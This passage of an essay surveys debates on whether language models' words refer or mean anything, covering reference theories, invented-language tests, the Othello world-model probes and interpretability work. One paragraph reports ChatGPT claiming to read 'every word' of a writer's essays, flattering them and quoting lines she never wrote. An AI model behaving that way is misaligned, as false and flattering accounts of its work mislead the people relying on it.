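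Some evidence suggests that the structures are similar. Piantadosi and Hill cite work by Abdou and colleagues, who found that a model trained on text had recovered key parts of the geometry of colour, and by Patel and Pavlick, who found that models needed only a few examples to connect their colour words to real colours. But the structures match only approximately, and colour is an unusually tidy subject, so words such as "wit" and "contract" may not match as closely as "lavender" does.

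Bender and Koller are still right, on this argument, that an octopus with no eyes cannot learn from text alone what "coconut" refers to, because it has nothing to match its words to. Bender granted in the chat that a "toe hold" combined with the structure of language could go a long way. If so, "meaning cannot be learned from form alone" is compatible with learning nearly all of meaning from form.

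### Languages nobody has written in

A model that was only a parrot in the strong sense should do badly when asked for text unlike anything people write. Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, tested this with invented languages, describing each in ordinary English and giving no examples of correct output. For every set of rules, they collected 50 answers each from GPT-4o, OLMo, a Qwen model with and without its reasoning mode, and a base Llama model not trained to follow instructions.

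One experiment used pairs of letters that are rare in English. The first prompt asked the model for an ordinary story. The second also asked for an ordinary story but listed the rare pairs. The third described the pairs as the building blocks of a new language and asked for a story in it. A system that merely echoes its prompt should use the pairs about equally often whenever the prompt lists them. GPT-4o evidently took account of what the list was for, since rare pairs made up 57 per cent of the letter pairs in a typical story when they belonged to the language, compared with 0.2 per cent when the prompt merely listed them and 0 per cent when it didn't.

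Other rules required a second, irrelevant verb with a special ending, or translation into a code that shared no characters with the prompt. Some models got some of the translations exactly right. The researchers searched eight large collections of training text for distinctive strings from their prompts and answers. They found only one of the strings, and it appeared in unrelated passages.

The results count strongly against the idea that these models only reproduce familiar sequences of words, but less against Bender and Koller's argument. The base Llama model, which comes closest to a pure language model, did worst. It partly followed some of the rules, but in the story experiment the researchers found no reliable difference between its use of the rare pairs when they were part of the language and when the prompt merely listed them. Every task also required the model only to produce one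 string of characters in response to another, and a model can follow a rule about verbs without its words having any connection to the world. Zimmerman and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown human-equivalent understanding.

### Giving the octopus eyes and arms

Bender and Koller allowed that a system could conceivably learn meaning if its training added some kind of grounding data to the text, to the extent that the data represents people's intents. They mention photographs, and dialogues with a record of whether each exchange succeeded. Developers now train many leading models on images and adjust most chatbots according to which answers people preferred. Read strictly, their 2020 argument is about a kind of system that few people still use.

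Images help with what text leaves out. Paik and colleagues found that models trained on pictures with captions were less affected by reporting bias about colour, though not free of it. Later results are uneven. *Color Names in Vision-Language Models* (2025) found that the names models gave to the colours of computer-rendered objects depended a good deal on the object. One model used common colour words for 55 per cent of plain colour samples but 90 per cent of objects.

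*Human-AI Perceptual Alignment by Playing Hues and Cues* (2026) had models choose the colour for a word on a grid, as in the board game. The models were close to people on "banana", "pumpkin" and "pig". For "apple", on which people strongly agreed, they chose a blue square, the same one they chose for "axolotl". This repeated error looks more like a default than an association with apples. Still, a text-only model from 2022 could usually produce the right colour word for a carrot, while models trained on pictures could not find red on a chart for an apple. Training on many pictures of apples evidently doesn't guarantee that a model can connect the word to the colour.

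The idea that pictures provide grounding also faces an objection in principle, which follows Searle's answer to the robot reply. A photograph of a coconut reaches the model as a list of numbers, and those numbers are as much data as the letters of "coconut" are. A defender of images will probably reply that coconuts caused the photograph, through light and a camera. But coconuts also helped cause the sentences that people wrote about them, through eyes and a writer. The defender must either accept that both routes connect the system to coconuts, though perhaps not equally well, or explain what is special about the camera.

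Action is different because it lets a system find out what happens when it changes something. Michael notes that the octopus might never be able to tell causes from correlations in the messages, however long it listens. With arms and some rope, it could lengthen the catapult's arm and see whether the coconut flew further. Bender and Koller's evidence about children also suggests that interaction matters more than pictures. They cite a finding that babies from English-speaking homes learned to tell Mandarin sounds apart when a Mandarin speaker played with them, but not when they heard the language on television, which also supplied pictures.

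For some subjects, developers have already given models what Bender and Koller said was missing. They defined the meaning of a Java program as the function from its inputs to its outputs, and a model that can run code gets those outputs directly. The same conclusion doesn't follow for coconuts. If a robot builds the catapult and drops the coconut on its own camera, it receives a correction that no message from A could have given it, but the correction still arrives as numbers. The robot was wrong about the coconut only if something inside it was about the coconut to begin with. Otherwise, it just produced an output that led to a bad result.

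## Whether a model's false sentence is about anything

A sentence can be wrong about something even if the book or machine it comes from has no beliefs. An old encyclopedia, for example, may contain a false sentence about the Italian mathematician Giuseppe Peano. Suppose a language model writes, "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete." Kurt Gödel proved this (roughly, that no workable set of axioms yields every truth about whole numbers), so most readers will call the sentence false. But it can be false about Peano only if the word "Peano" refers to him. If the word refers to nobody, the model has produced a string that merely looks like English and isn't wrong about anything.

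### How a name reaches a dead mathematician

In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) imagine someone at a picnic who sees ants form a pattern that looks just like the sentence about Peano. At the same moment she gets a text with the same words from Luke, who is taking a logic class. Luke's message makes a false claim, while the ants' pattern makes no claim at all. Yet Luke knows almost nothing about Peano. He has only read a one-sentence article that contained the same error, and he could not tell Peano from Gödel.

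If a name referred to whoever best fitted the speaker's beliefs, Luke's "Peano" would refer to Gödel, and his message would be true. That seems wrong, so something other than Luke's beliefs must connect the word to Peano. In the 1970s, the philosophers Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam argued that this connection depends largely on facts outside the speaker's head, a view called externalism.

On Kripke's account, someone names a person or thing, and the name keeps its reference as it passes from one user to the next. Luke took "Peano" from the article, whose author took it from someone else, and the chain runs back to Peano. Putnam added that people can defer to experts. Someone who can't tell elms from beeches still says something false if he points to an elm and says, "That's a beech," so his word "beech" must refer to beeches.

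Putnam also imagined a Twin Earth, where the liquid in the rivers seems just like water but has a different chemical composition. Before anyone knew chemistry, people on the two planets would have had the same beliefs about the liquid in their rivers, but each population's word "water" would still have referred to the liquid on its own planet.

Bender and Koller argued that a system given only text could not learn what the words refer to. Mandelkern and Linzen answer the slightly different question of whether the words refer at all, whatever the system has learned. Luke can't inspect the history of the word "Peano" and is wrong about whom it leads back to, but his word still refers to Peano. The words in a model's training text have the same kind of history. A model trained on Luke's article would get the name from the same source as Luke did.

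### What the chain needs

Not every causal link passes a reference on. Kripke pointed out that someone might hear the name "Napoleon" and decide it would suit her pet aardvark. She got the word from people who were talking about the emperor, but she isn't talking about him. Kripke therefore required anyone who picks up a name to intend to use it with the same reference as the person they heard it from.

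Mandelkern and Linzen consider how demanding this intention has to be. It can't be an intention to refer to whoever fits one's beliefs, because Luke would then be referring to Gödel. It can't require explicit thoughts about reference either, since small children use names successfully without them. They suggest that an implicit intention to use words as one's community does might be enough, but leave open whether language models have even that, and whether models belong to a speech community. Chatbots converse in fairly ordinary ways, which makes them look more like Luke than like the ants, but Mandelkern and Linzen treat this as provisional evidence.

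They finish with the case of Izzy, who has spent his whole life in a sensory deprivation chamber with only a text screen that responds to his brainwaves. He gradually learns to exchange messages and eventually sends the sentence about Peano. Most people would presumably accept that he has referred to Peano, so isolation from the world does not prevent reference. But Izzy is human, and readers will assume that he intends something by his messages. The case therefore removes one objection to saying that models' words refer, but does not settle the question of intention.

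### The case that the outputs are meaningless

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, think the missing intention is decisive. Their argument has two premises:

1. An expression has a literal meaning on a particular occasion only if its producer has certain intentions.
2. Language models cannot plausibly have those intentions.

If both are true, the model's sentence about Peano isn't false, because it has no meaning.

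Hattiangadi and Schoubye support the first premise with an example of an ambiguous word. Sita sees something stuck in a window, mistakes it for the flying mammal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment and assumes she means that kind of bat. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that Sita said something false. If so, her intention fixed what "bat" meant, even though her listeners had a more sensible interpretation available.

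They then extend the point to all words. Marks and sounds have no meaning of their own, and a community could have adopted any of countless conventions for them. "There is something in the boot" is about footwear in Canadian English but may be about a car in British English. Something has to settle which conventions apply, and they think only the speaker's intentions can. The intention need not be conscious. It is enough that a thought involving the concept of the flying mammal explains why Sita said "bat".

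They support the second premise by describing how models work. The program that splits text into tokens is designed for efficiency, so many tokens are not units of meaning, and "bat" gets the same number whichever kind of bat the writer meant. Developers can train the same sort of network on protein sequences or brain scans, and nothing in its numbers marks them as standing for words. Training rewards predicting tokens, so any implicit beliefs a model had would be about tokens. When someone asks Sita how to get from Jackson Heights to New York University, she remembers facts about the F train, but a model, they argue, has no memories of either place to consult.

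Hattiangadi and Schoubye agree with externalists that people can borrow a word's reference while knowing hardly anything about the thing it refers to. But they insist, with Kripke, that the borrower must intend to borrow it. In their version of the Peano story, Lucy acquires a concept of Peano from a web page, and this concept explains her later uses of his name. If she also named an aardvark Peano, she would need a second concept. They think models have no such concepts, so a word's history in the training text does not give a model's output a reference.

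They also raise a problem for the related proposal that a name in a model's output refers to the main causal source of the information associated with it. If the model has a single vector (a list of numbers) for "Muhammad", there may be no main source among the millions of people with that name. Or the main source may be Muhammad Ali, in which case a message to another Muhammad about his credit score would refer to the boxer.

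The points about "bat" and "Muhammad" are weaker than they look, because a token has a single vector only when it enters the network. The network then adjusts the vector based on the surrounding words, and researchers have found that different senses of a word end up with different vectors. A model therefore has some way to distinguish a bat in a cave from one in a cricket pavilion. Hattiangadi and Schoubye can reply that telling two senses apart is not the same as intending one of them. The second premise then depends mainly on the training objective and on the absence of anything like Sita's memories, but a system trained to predict words may acquire other abilities. The blogger anotherpanacea, in *Denotation Without Answerability*, adds that people have intentions even though a description of their neurons firing would not include intentions either.

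If a model's outputs are meaningless, we need to explain how people learn from them. Hattiangadi and Schoubye's explanation is that readers pretend, usually without noticing, that a competent speaker wrote the text. They call the result "ersatz meaning". On their account, a reader who comes to believe from a model's output that Peano proved incompleteness has a false belief, but the reader supplied its content.

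### What a sentence means and what a speaker means

Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, present the dispute as three claims that can't all be true: chatbots' output is meaningful, output is meaningful only if its producer has communicative intentions, and chatbots have no such intentions. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reject the first claim, while Stone and Stojnić reject the second. They use Kripke's distinction between what a sentence means and what a speaker means by it.

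Slips of the tongue show that what a speaker means can differ from what her sentence means. A quiz contestant wants to say that cats belong to the family Felidae, but "rats" comes out. She loses the point because her sentence is false, although she never intended to say anything about rats. In another example, a doctor means to text his child, "Don't forget the test at 4pm," but sends it to a nurse. If the nurse then tests a patient at four, she can fairly say that she followed the doctor's instructions, because she read the sentence correctly even though she was wrong about what he meant.

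Stone and Stojnić therefore need another way to determine which word somebody has produced. They propose that the word depends on which item the speaker's language system selected from its stored vocabulary, and on the chain of earlier uses behind that item. In people, this selection is automatic and sometimes goes wrong. They argue that a trained network also selects stored items with the right history, so its words have their ordinary meanings, just as a chess program's moves count as chess moves although the program does not intend to follow the rules. The aardvark's name is a different word with the same spelling as the emperor's.

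Their account also implies that what Sita said was false, because she selected the word for the animal, so the example does not show that intentions are needed to explain why. The slips prove less than Stone and Stojnić want, however. The contestant did not intend to say "rats", but she did intend to speak English and answer the question. Someone who thinks meaning requires intentions can say that these general intentions kept her words meaningful. A slip shows that a sentence can be meaningful even when one intention fails, but it does not show that a system with no intentions at all can produce meaningful sentences.

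Stone and Stojnić have a practical reason for wanting chatbot text to be meaningful. In 2025 the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to help her choose essays to send to a literary agent. It told her that it was reading "every word", praised her work and quoted lines that she had not written. Anyone who calls these statements false assumes that they mean something. Hattiangadi and Schoubye can instead say that the statements are false on their most natural interpretation, which is a clumsier way to make much the same criticism.

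Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, also separates the meaning of words from the state of the system that produces them. Grindrod doubts that learning to predict text gives a model's internal states the right connection to the world. A network could learn to continue texts very well in an artificial language whose expressions referred to nothing. But anyone who uses a word relies on an existing language, so the word can be about something even if none of its producer's internal states are.

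One theory that Grindrod applies to models comes from the philosopher Gareth Evans, who distinguished the producers of a naming practice from its consumers. The producers of "Peano" knew the man, could recognize him and added to what people associated with his name. Consumers rely on that shared information. Almost everyone alive today is only a consumer of this name, and Grindrod argues that language models are consumers too, because they have absorbed the information from text. Evans also required a speaker to intend to take part in the practice. Grindrod leaves this requirement out, so the argument will not persuade anyone who thinks it is essential.

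The other theory is Ruth Millikan's. She holds that people keep reproducing a word because it is useful to both speakers and hearers, and that a particular use of the word has meaning if this history helps explain why the word appeared. The history of "Peano" plays no part in explaining the ants' pattern, but Grindrod argues that it does help explain a language model's output, because the model has learned what leads people to use the word.

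### How crude a generator can be

Some devices much simpler than language models also produce false sentences. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) work out which ones do, assuming that the devices have no beliefs or intentions and that their text gets its meaning from human-written originals. The table lists their conclusions.

| Device | How it produces text | Can its sentences be false? |
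|---|---|---|
| Photocopier | Copies a whole page | Yes |
| Single-word model | Copies words at random from human text | No, although each word may refer |
| Word-pair model | Picks each word by what tends to follow the previous one | Probably not |
| Name-swapper | Takes a human sentence and replaces its names at random | Yes |
| Large language model | Predicts each token from a long stretch of earlier text | Yes |

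The single-word model might print the sentence about Peano by chance. Its "Peano" would refer to him, because it is a copy of a word that did, but the words together would not make a claim. The word-pair model does only a little better, since it connects "Peano" to "arithmetic" only through the word "proved". The name-swapper starts with "Shakespeare was born in 1564" and may print "Barack Obama was born in 1564". That sentence is meaningful and false even if nobody has ever considered it, because the device reliably preserves the structure of the original.

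Lederman and Mahowald think language models preserve something similar, which they call intelligibility. A model trained on intelligible text produces intelligible text, and one trained on gibberish would produce gibberish. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that models respond only to statistical patterns. If another community wrote texts with exactly the same patterns as English but gave the words wildly different meanings, a model trained on those texts would end up identical to one trained on English. But that community would understand its own texts, and the model's output would be intelligible to them too. Externalists also expect such cases, because the people of Earth and Twin Earth can be in the same internal states while their words refer to different liquids.

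A name that appears in no human original is a harder case for Lederman and Mahowald's account. They asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure, invent a new name for that person and give true facts. It described "Marion Starlight", who served on the Committee of Public Safety during the French Revolution and was executed during the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, though presumably nobody had used it for him before. Lederman and Mahowald take this as some evidence that the model intended to refer to him, at least for people who think that a system has whatever intentions best explain its behaviour. In reply, Stone and Stojnić imagine a friend who plays the same game with the politician Paul Barras in mind but misremembers the facts. The friend's description would still be about Robespierre, so they see no need to look for the intention behind it.

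Sometimes a model invents the thing as well as the name. The blogger anotherpanacea discusses *Matter of Bourguignon*, a nonexistent legal case that a lawyer cited in a brief. No chain of use leads back to a real case, so a sentence about the ruling can't be wrong about the case the way Luke's message is wrong about Peano. The sentence can still be false on Bertrand Russell's analysis, because it implies that the case exists. The lawyer had to answer for the citation because her profession required her to find the case and read it.

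### A model a thousand times larger

Training a model a thousand times larger on the same kind of text would not give its word "Peano" a better history, since a single sentence was enough for Luke. Smoother conversation might strengthen the case for counting the model as a member of the speech community. As Mandelkern and Linzen mention, the larger model might also represent people's intentions more accurately in order to predict what they write, but a system can represent other people's intentions without having any of its own.

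Greater fluency would hardly change Hattiangadi and Schoubye's argument. Their first premise is about meaning in general, and they support the second with facts about tokens, training and the type of network, which would stay the same. They also mention that models give inconsistent answers to the same question. A larger model might do this less often, but they could drop the point without much loss. Stone and Stojnić think their own standard is so low that current chatbots already meet it. They add that features such as written reasoning make it harder, if anything, to attribute communicative intentions to a system.

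Grindrod thinks a word-pair model fails Millikan's test because its analysis of how people use words is too shallow, whereas a large language model passes. Size matters for passing the test, but once a model has passed, making it larger does not make its sentences any more meaningful.

Further scaling matters most if reference requires more than a chain. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (Rhee, 2026) argues that people judge what a speaker refers to by a whole pattern of use, including drawing distinctions, accepting corrections and keeping track of the subject. A model that reliably distinguishes Paris in France from Paris in Texas shows more of this pattern than one that confuses them. A larger model could show still more, though Rhee thinks any reference it achieved would derive from human use of language.

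None of these views allows a reader to infer from a false sentence that the system that produced it is mistaken. Even Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that a photocopy keeps the meaning of its original. A photocopy of Luke's article therefore contains a false sentence about Peano, but nobody thinks the photocopier is mistaken about him. A language model does far more than copy, so it may have an internal state that represents Peano incorrectly. But its sentence would be false even without such a state, so evidence of one has to come from inside the network.

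## The network that learned Othello from lists of moves

Board games are a good place to look for such a state, because the rules determine what the board should look like after every move. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small network on written lists of Othello moves. The network's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a list, contained a record of the board, and altering that record changed the moves it predicted. *Map Users and Mapmakers* (2026) notes that Andrew Ng drew on this experiment when he said that language models understand the world to some extent.

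### Training on moves alone

Othello players take turns putting black and white discs on a board of 64 squares, which starts with two discs of each colour in the middle. A move is legal only if it traps at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour. If Black opens at C5, for example, the new disc traps the white one on D5 against a black one on E5. D5 turns black, and White can reply at C4, C6 or E6. A disc may change colour many times in a game, so a list of moves does not directly show what colour the disc on a given square is now.

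The network had about 25 million parameters and a vocabulary of 60 words, one for each square except the middle four. Nobody gave it the rules or told it that C4 is next to C5. Li and colleagues trained one version on 20 million computer-generated games of random legal moves, and another on about 112,000 championship games.

After training on random games, the network gave its highest probability to an illegal move only 0.01 per cent of the time. To check that it hadn't memorized the games, Li and colleagues trained another copy without the games that opened at C5, which removed a quarter of all possible games. That copy still did so only 0.02 per cent of the time.

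### Reading the board from the activations

To find out whether the network kept track of the board, Li and colleagues used probes, which are small classifiers that researchers train separately on a network's activations. A linear probe computes a score w · x + b for each possible state of a square (black, white or empty) and picks the state with the highest score. The list x contains the 512 activations at one layer, w is a list of weights and b is a constant. A nonlinear probe has an extra layer, so it can detect more complicated patterns.

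The table gives error rates in per cent, using the best layer for each probe.

| Network | Illegal favourite moves | Linear probe errors | Nonlinear probe errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 93.29 | 26.7 | 25.4 |
| Championship games | 5.17 | 23.6 | 9.4 |
| Random games | 0.01 | 20.4 | 1.7 |

Always answering "empty" would be wrong about 47 per cent of the time. Probes of the untrained network beat this because even random parameters preserve some information about the moves. Their results also help address a common worry, that a nonlinear probe might compute the board itself rather than read it from the network. If a probe could do that from any trace of the moves, its error rate on the untrained network should have been much lower.

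The linear probes did badly because they were trained to sort squares by colour. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, trained linear probes to sort squares into "mine", "yours" and "empty", where "mine" means belonging to whoever moves next. A black disc that never flips is therefore "yours" before White's move and "mine" before Black's. With these labels, accuracy rose from about 75 per cent to 99.6. The network predicts moves for both players, and the rule for a legal move is the same for both when stated in terms of "mine" and "yours".

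Some of the probes' accuracy could come from simpler information, such as which squares the players have used and how recently. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares the probes with summaries of the moves made without simulating any disc flips, and concludes that the claim about an internal board holds most strongly for "mine" and "yours".

### Changing a square

A probe can show that information is present without showing that the network uses it. Li and colleagues therefore altered the activations until the probe reported a different colour for one square, then let the network finish its computation. Suppose they changed D5 from black to white after the opening at C5. If the network used the altered information, it should drop C6 from White's possible replies, add B5, D3 and F5, and keep C4 and E6.

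They made 1,000 such edits. For each, they took as many of the network's top predictions as there were legal moves on the edited board, then counted the illegal moves included and the legal ones missed. They found 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 when they left the activations alone. Each illegal move included also meant a legal one missed, so 0.12 errors means one wrong move in about seventeen positions. In another 1,000 cases they created boards that no legal game could reach, so the network could not have memorized replies to them, and the errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06.

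Nanda and colleagues got similar results by adding a multiple of the "mine", "yours" or "empty" direction to the activations. Changing a disc's owner this way left 0.10 errors per position, and erasing a disc left 0.02. These edits are the best evidence that the network uses a record of the board, because they produced the particular changes that the rules require.

### Local rules and impossible streets

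The network may update its record of the board with many narrow rules rather than one general rule. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) describes earlier work that found a neuron which fires after a flanking move and helps flip the trapped discs in that record. Enough of these neurons, each covering a few squares, could get almost every board right without a general rule for flipping, but the network would still be updating a board. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) places rule-like neurons inside a process that first updates the board and then uses it to predict legal moves.

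The network also seems to take shortcuts. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, the correct moves often appeared in an earlier layer than the complete board. As the board fills up, a larger share of the empty squares are legal moves, so simpler rules may be enough. Edits to the network's internal board still worked late in the game, with 0.112 errors per position, so the board still influenced its predictions. But Cao and colleagues found that the total probability the network gave to illegal moves grew as games went on, reaching 7.1 per cent by move 58.

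In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) explain why good predictions are weak evidence of a good internal model. They imagine a version of Connect 4 with seven columns and 1,000 rows, in which players keep dropping discs until the board is full. A program that ignores the board and picks a column at random will make a legal move more than 99 per cent of the time, because columns rarely fill up until near the end.

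Their own standard looks at whole continuations. A model recovers a world if, for every state q and every sequence s that leads to it,

L_W(q) = L_m(s)

L_W(q) is the set of continuations that the rules allow from state q, and L_m(s) is the set to which the model gives more than a negligible probability after sequence s. A compression test uses these sets to check whether the model allows the same continuations after two sequences that reach the same state. A distinction test checks whether the model can tell two different states apart by the continuations that only one of them allows.

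Vafa and colleagues applied the tests to networks trained on turn-by-turn directions between the start and end points of New York taxi rides. The networks nearly always predicted a possible turn and usually found the shortest route, and their activations appeared to encode the current location. But the street map the researchers reconstructed from the networks' output had streets at impossible angles and flyovers that do not exist. The networks also performed poorly when a detour forced them off the expected route.

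This result is a warning about probes, since finding a location in the activations did not mean that the network had a coherent map. Othello networks vary, however. Cao and colleagues report that the network trained on random games treats two move sequences that lead to the same board alike, while the one trained on championship games does not. Replacing even a small fraction of the championship network's moves with other legal ones makes most of its games invalid. Experts avoid many legal moves, so tracking squares that matter only in unusual positions does little to help a network predict their games.

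### What researchers have found in large models

In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) review similar work on models that people use. In much of this work, researchers look for features, which are directions in the activations that correspond to something recognizable. One feature responds to the word "eye" in several languages, to the colon in a typed smiling face, and to computer code that draws an eye.

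Circuit tracing, which researchers at Anthropic developed in 2025, shows how features work together on a particular prompt. The researchers replace parts of the model with a stand-in built from features and diagram how strongly each feature affects the others. To test the diagram, they alter features in the original model and check whether its output changes as predicted. Beckmann and Queloz list circuits for tasks such as making a diagnosis, refusing a dangerous request and deciding where to break a line of text.

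One of these studies tested a guess Piantadosi and Hill made in 2022, that models plan ahead when they write. Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a couplet's first line, which ended in "grab it". Features for "rabbit" were active before the model wrote any of the second line, which then ended in "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed those features, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". So it had chosen a likely rhyme in advance, even though it writes one token at a time.

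These methods still leave most of what a model does unexplained. Lindsey and colleagues said that tracing gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Beckmann and Queloz also mention a dispute over whether some of the features found by a common tool are statistical accidents rather than features the model uses.

There is less evidence on whether scale changes how a model works inside. Even a small network can form an internal board. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that a linear probe succeeded on a model with a single layer. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven kinds of language model on Othello, including much newer ones such as Mistral and Qwen2.5, and found very similar board features in all of them. Training data made a bigger difference in Li and colleagues' experiment,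 which compared two networks of the same size. The nonlinear probe error was 1.7 per cent for the network trained on random games and 9.4 per cent for the other. The random games were both more varied and far more numerous, so we can't tell how much of the difference came from variety and how much from quantity.

In *The Geometry of Thought*, Anderson (2026) compared models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters as they wrote out their reasoning. For legal problems, the number of dimensions needed to capture 95 per cent of the variation in their activations fell from 501 in the smaller model to 274 in the larger. It stayed at 501 for mathematics and fell only from 237 to 235 for science. Anderson concludes that scale reorganizes reasoning in some fields but not others. But the smaller model was Llama 3 and the larger one Llama 3.1, so changes in training could explain the difference, and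 two models are too few to establish a trend.

### Wrong about a board, or misread?

Suppose that after Black opens at C5, a probe reads D5 as white when it is black. The probe may be at fault. Nanda and colleagues' best probes misread about 0.4 per cent of squares, or roughly one square in every four boards, but the move the network rates most likely is illegal only once in 10,000 positions. Most misread squares evidently do not lead to an illegal top-rated move, though many would not have affected that move anyway.

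The other predictions are more informative. If the network still predicts C4, C6 and E6, its later layers are using a black D5 and the probe has misread the colour. If it drops C6 and adds B5, D3 and F5, the wrong colour has affected its predictions.

Even then, a sceptic may deny that the network has represented a board. Beckmann and Queloz consider a comparison with a climate model that has no variable for the jet stream. Someone with the right background knowledge could find the jet stream in the model's numbers, but would not say that the model understood jet streams. Beckmann and Queloz reply that a linear probe can easily read the Othello board from the network, that the probes' directions are laid out roughly like the board's grid, and that editing the board inside the network changes the moves it predicts. The layout is the weakest of these points, because Li and colleagues found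 a jumbled version of the grid even with an untrained network, and nobody has shown that the trained network uses the layout.

A state needs more than a causal role to be capable of error. Smoke carries information about fire and can set off an alarm, but it can't misrepresent fire. Many philosophers therefore say that a state can be wrong only if it has a function, and that its function depends on its history. Hearts have the function of pumping blood because earlier hearts kept animals alive by pumping it, which is why animals have hearts today. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) gives the example of brain cells that evolved to detect edges. These cells misrepresent the scene when an optical illusion makes them fire where there is no edge.

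Fred Dretske discussed a simpler case in the 1980s. Some marine bacteria contain tiny magnets that line them up with the earth's magnetic field. In the northern hemisphere, following the field takes them down into the low-oxygen water they need to survive. Someone holding a bar magnet nearby can lead them up to their deaths. We might say either that the bacterium's magnet misrepresented where the safe water is, or that it correctly indicated the direction of the local magnetic field and the bacterium was unlucky.

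Ruth Millikan, whose theory of words Grindrod applied to chatbots, would settle this by asking what the rest of the system needs. The parts that move the bacterium keep it alive only if the magnet points towards water with little oxygen, so on her view the magnet represents the direction of that water. Dretske put more weight on learning. He held that a state acquires a function when learning gives it control over behaviour because of what it indicates.

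Both accounts fit the Othello network quite well. Training kept the state for D5, and its connections to later layers, because together they improved predictions. In random games, a good prediction spreads probability over the legal moves, and the later layers can do this reliably only if the state matches the board. So if the state wrongly marks D5 as white and the later layers then favour B5, the network has misrepresented D5. When researchers edit the state, the edit has the same effect as the bar magnet. But if a pattern never helped the network make predictions during training, a probe that finds "white" in it has found only a correlation.

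It is harder to say exactly what the state represents. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) describes a network trained to predict Othello moves and then trained further to report the whole board. The boards it reported were often wrong but still allowed the correct next moves. Perhaps such a network represents only which moves are legal. If so, confusing two boards that allow the same moves is not a mistake by the network's own function, and an observer who calls it one assumes that the network represents more than it does. Li and colleagues' edits are evidence that their network represents a fuller board, since changing one square altered several moves at once, as the rules require. The evidence for a full board is therefore stronger for their network than for networks of this kind in general.

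### Can text supply the function?

Coelho Mollo and Millière use these theories to answer what they call the vector grounding problem, which is how the vectors a language model computes with could be about anything in the world without a person to interpret them. For a vector to be about something, they say, it must carry information about that thing, perhaps indirectly through the people who wrote the training text, and training must have selected it because it carries that information.

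Coelho Mollo and Millière think that pretraining on text can sometimes meet both conditions, and their main example is the Othello network. They argue that because descriptions far outnumber situations, tracking the situation can be more efficient for a network than memorizing the descriptions. In a later post about the paper, they call this argument more tentative than their argument about later training, and say it is most plausible in domains with strict formal rules.

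Othello is an unusually favourable case because the list of moves completely determines the board. If a player puts a disc on D3 but writes down D6, the network can only follow the written move, and nothing in its training rewarded it for matching the actual discs instead. Someone could therefore say that the network's internal board is a complicated property of the text. A sentence about rain doesn't determine whether it is raining, so success at Othello shows little about whether a chatbot's states are about the weather.

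For chatbots, Coelho Mollo and Millière rely more on training that rewards factual accuracy. If raters prefer true answers, training preserves the states that help the model produce them, and whether those states succeed depends on how the world is. This seems right, but raters can reward only what they believe to be true. If most of them thought that Peano had proved arithmetic incomplete, training would favour states that matched their mistake. It is then unclear whether the function of those states is to track the facts or the raters' opinions, the same problem Dretske raised about the bacterium.

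The theory also makes a state's content depend on its history. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine an untrained model whose random parameters happen to match those of a trained one. It would write the same text, but they say its states would not be about anything, because nothing had selected them. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks whether models could be as successful without this kind of grounding, and the example shows that in principle they could. If the theory is correct, performance alone cannot show that a model's states have content, however large the model.

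Cojocariu (2026) argues in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?* that no theory of this kind can work, because every account of grounding is only another description in words, and words cannot produce grounding. But a theory of grounding can be true without producing any, just as a description of how magnets guide bacteria can be true without guiding them. Wojciech Kryszak raises a better objection in a comment on Coelho Mollo and Millière's post. Engineers also adjust the internal states of an ordinary automatic controller, such as one that regulates a heater, so that those states guide successful behaviour. If that is enough for content, then even the controller's states have content. Coelho Mollo and Millière can accept this, because they do not claim that a system with such states has a mind or understands anything.

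### Degrees of understanding

Beckmann and Queloz describe understanding as grasping connections. They distinguish three kinds of understanding, each with its own sort of mechanism.

Conceptual understanding connects different appearances of the same thing. One example is a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures. Its strongest responses are only to that bridge. When researchers set the feature to ten times its normal maximum and asked the model what its physical form was, the model answered that it was the bridge.

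A model with state-of-the-world understanding connects concepts into facts, such as that the bridge is in San Francisco, and can track facts as they change. Beckmann and Queloz count the Othello network as an example, but warn that a board of 64 squares is far simpler than the world.

Principled understanding replaces many separate facts with a rule that explains them. In the main example, Neel Nanda and other colleagues trained a one-layer network to add numbers modulo 113, which means adding them and keeping the remainder after dividing by 113. So 55 + 71 is 126, and the answer is 13. The network first memorized its examples and failed on new ones. After about 10,000 passes through the examples, it began to get nearly all the new ones right as well. The researchers found that it was now treating numbers as angles on a circle and giving each possible answer c a score that amounts to

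score(c) = Σ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

The sum has one term for each of five values of k, which set how many times the numbers wrap around the circle. Every term equals 1 for the correct answer. An answer that is off by one would score 0.998 with k = 1, but about −0.94 with k = 50. Adding several terms therefore makes the correct answer stand out. Longer training had changed how the network worked without any increase in its size.

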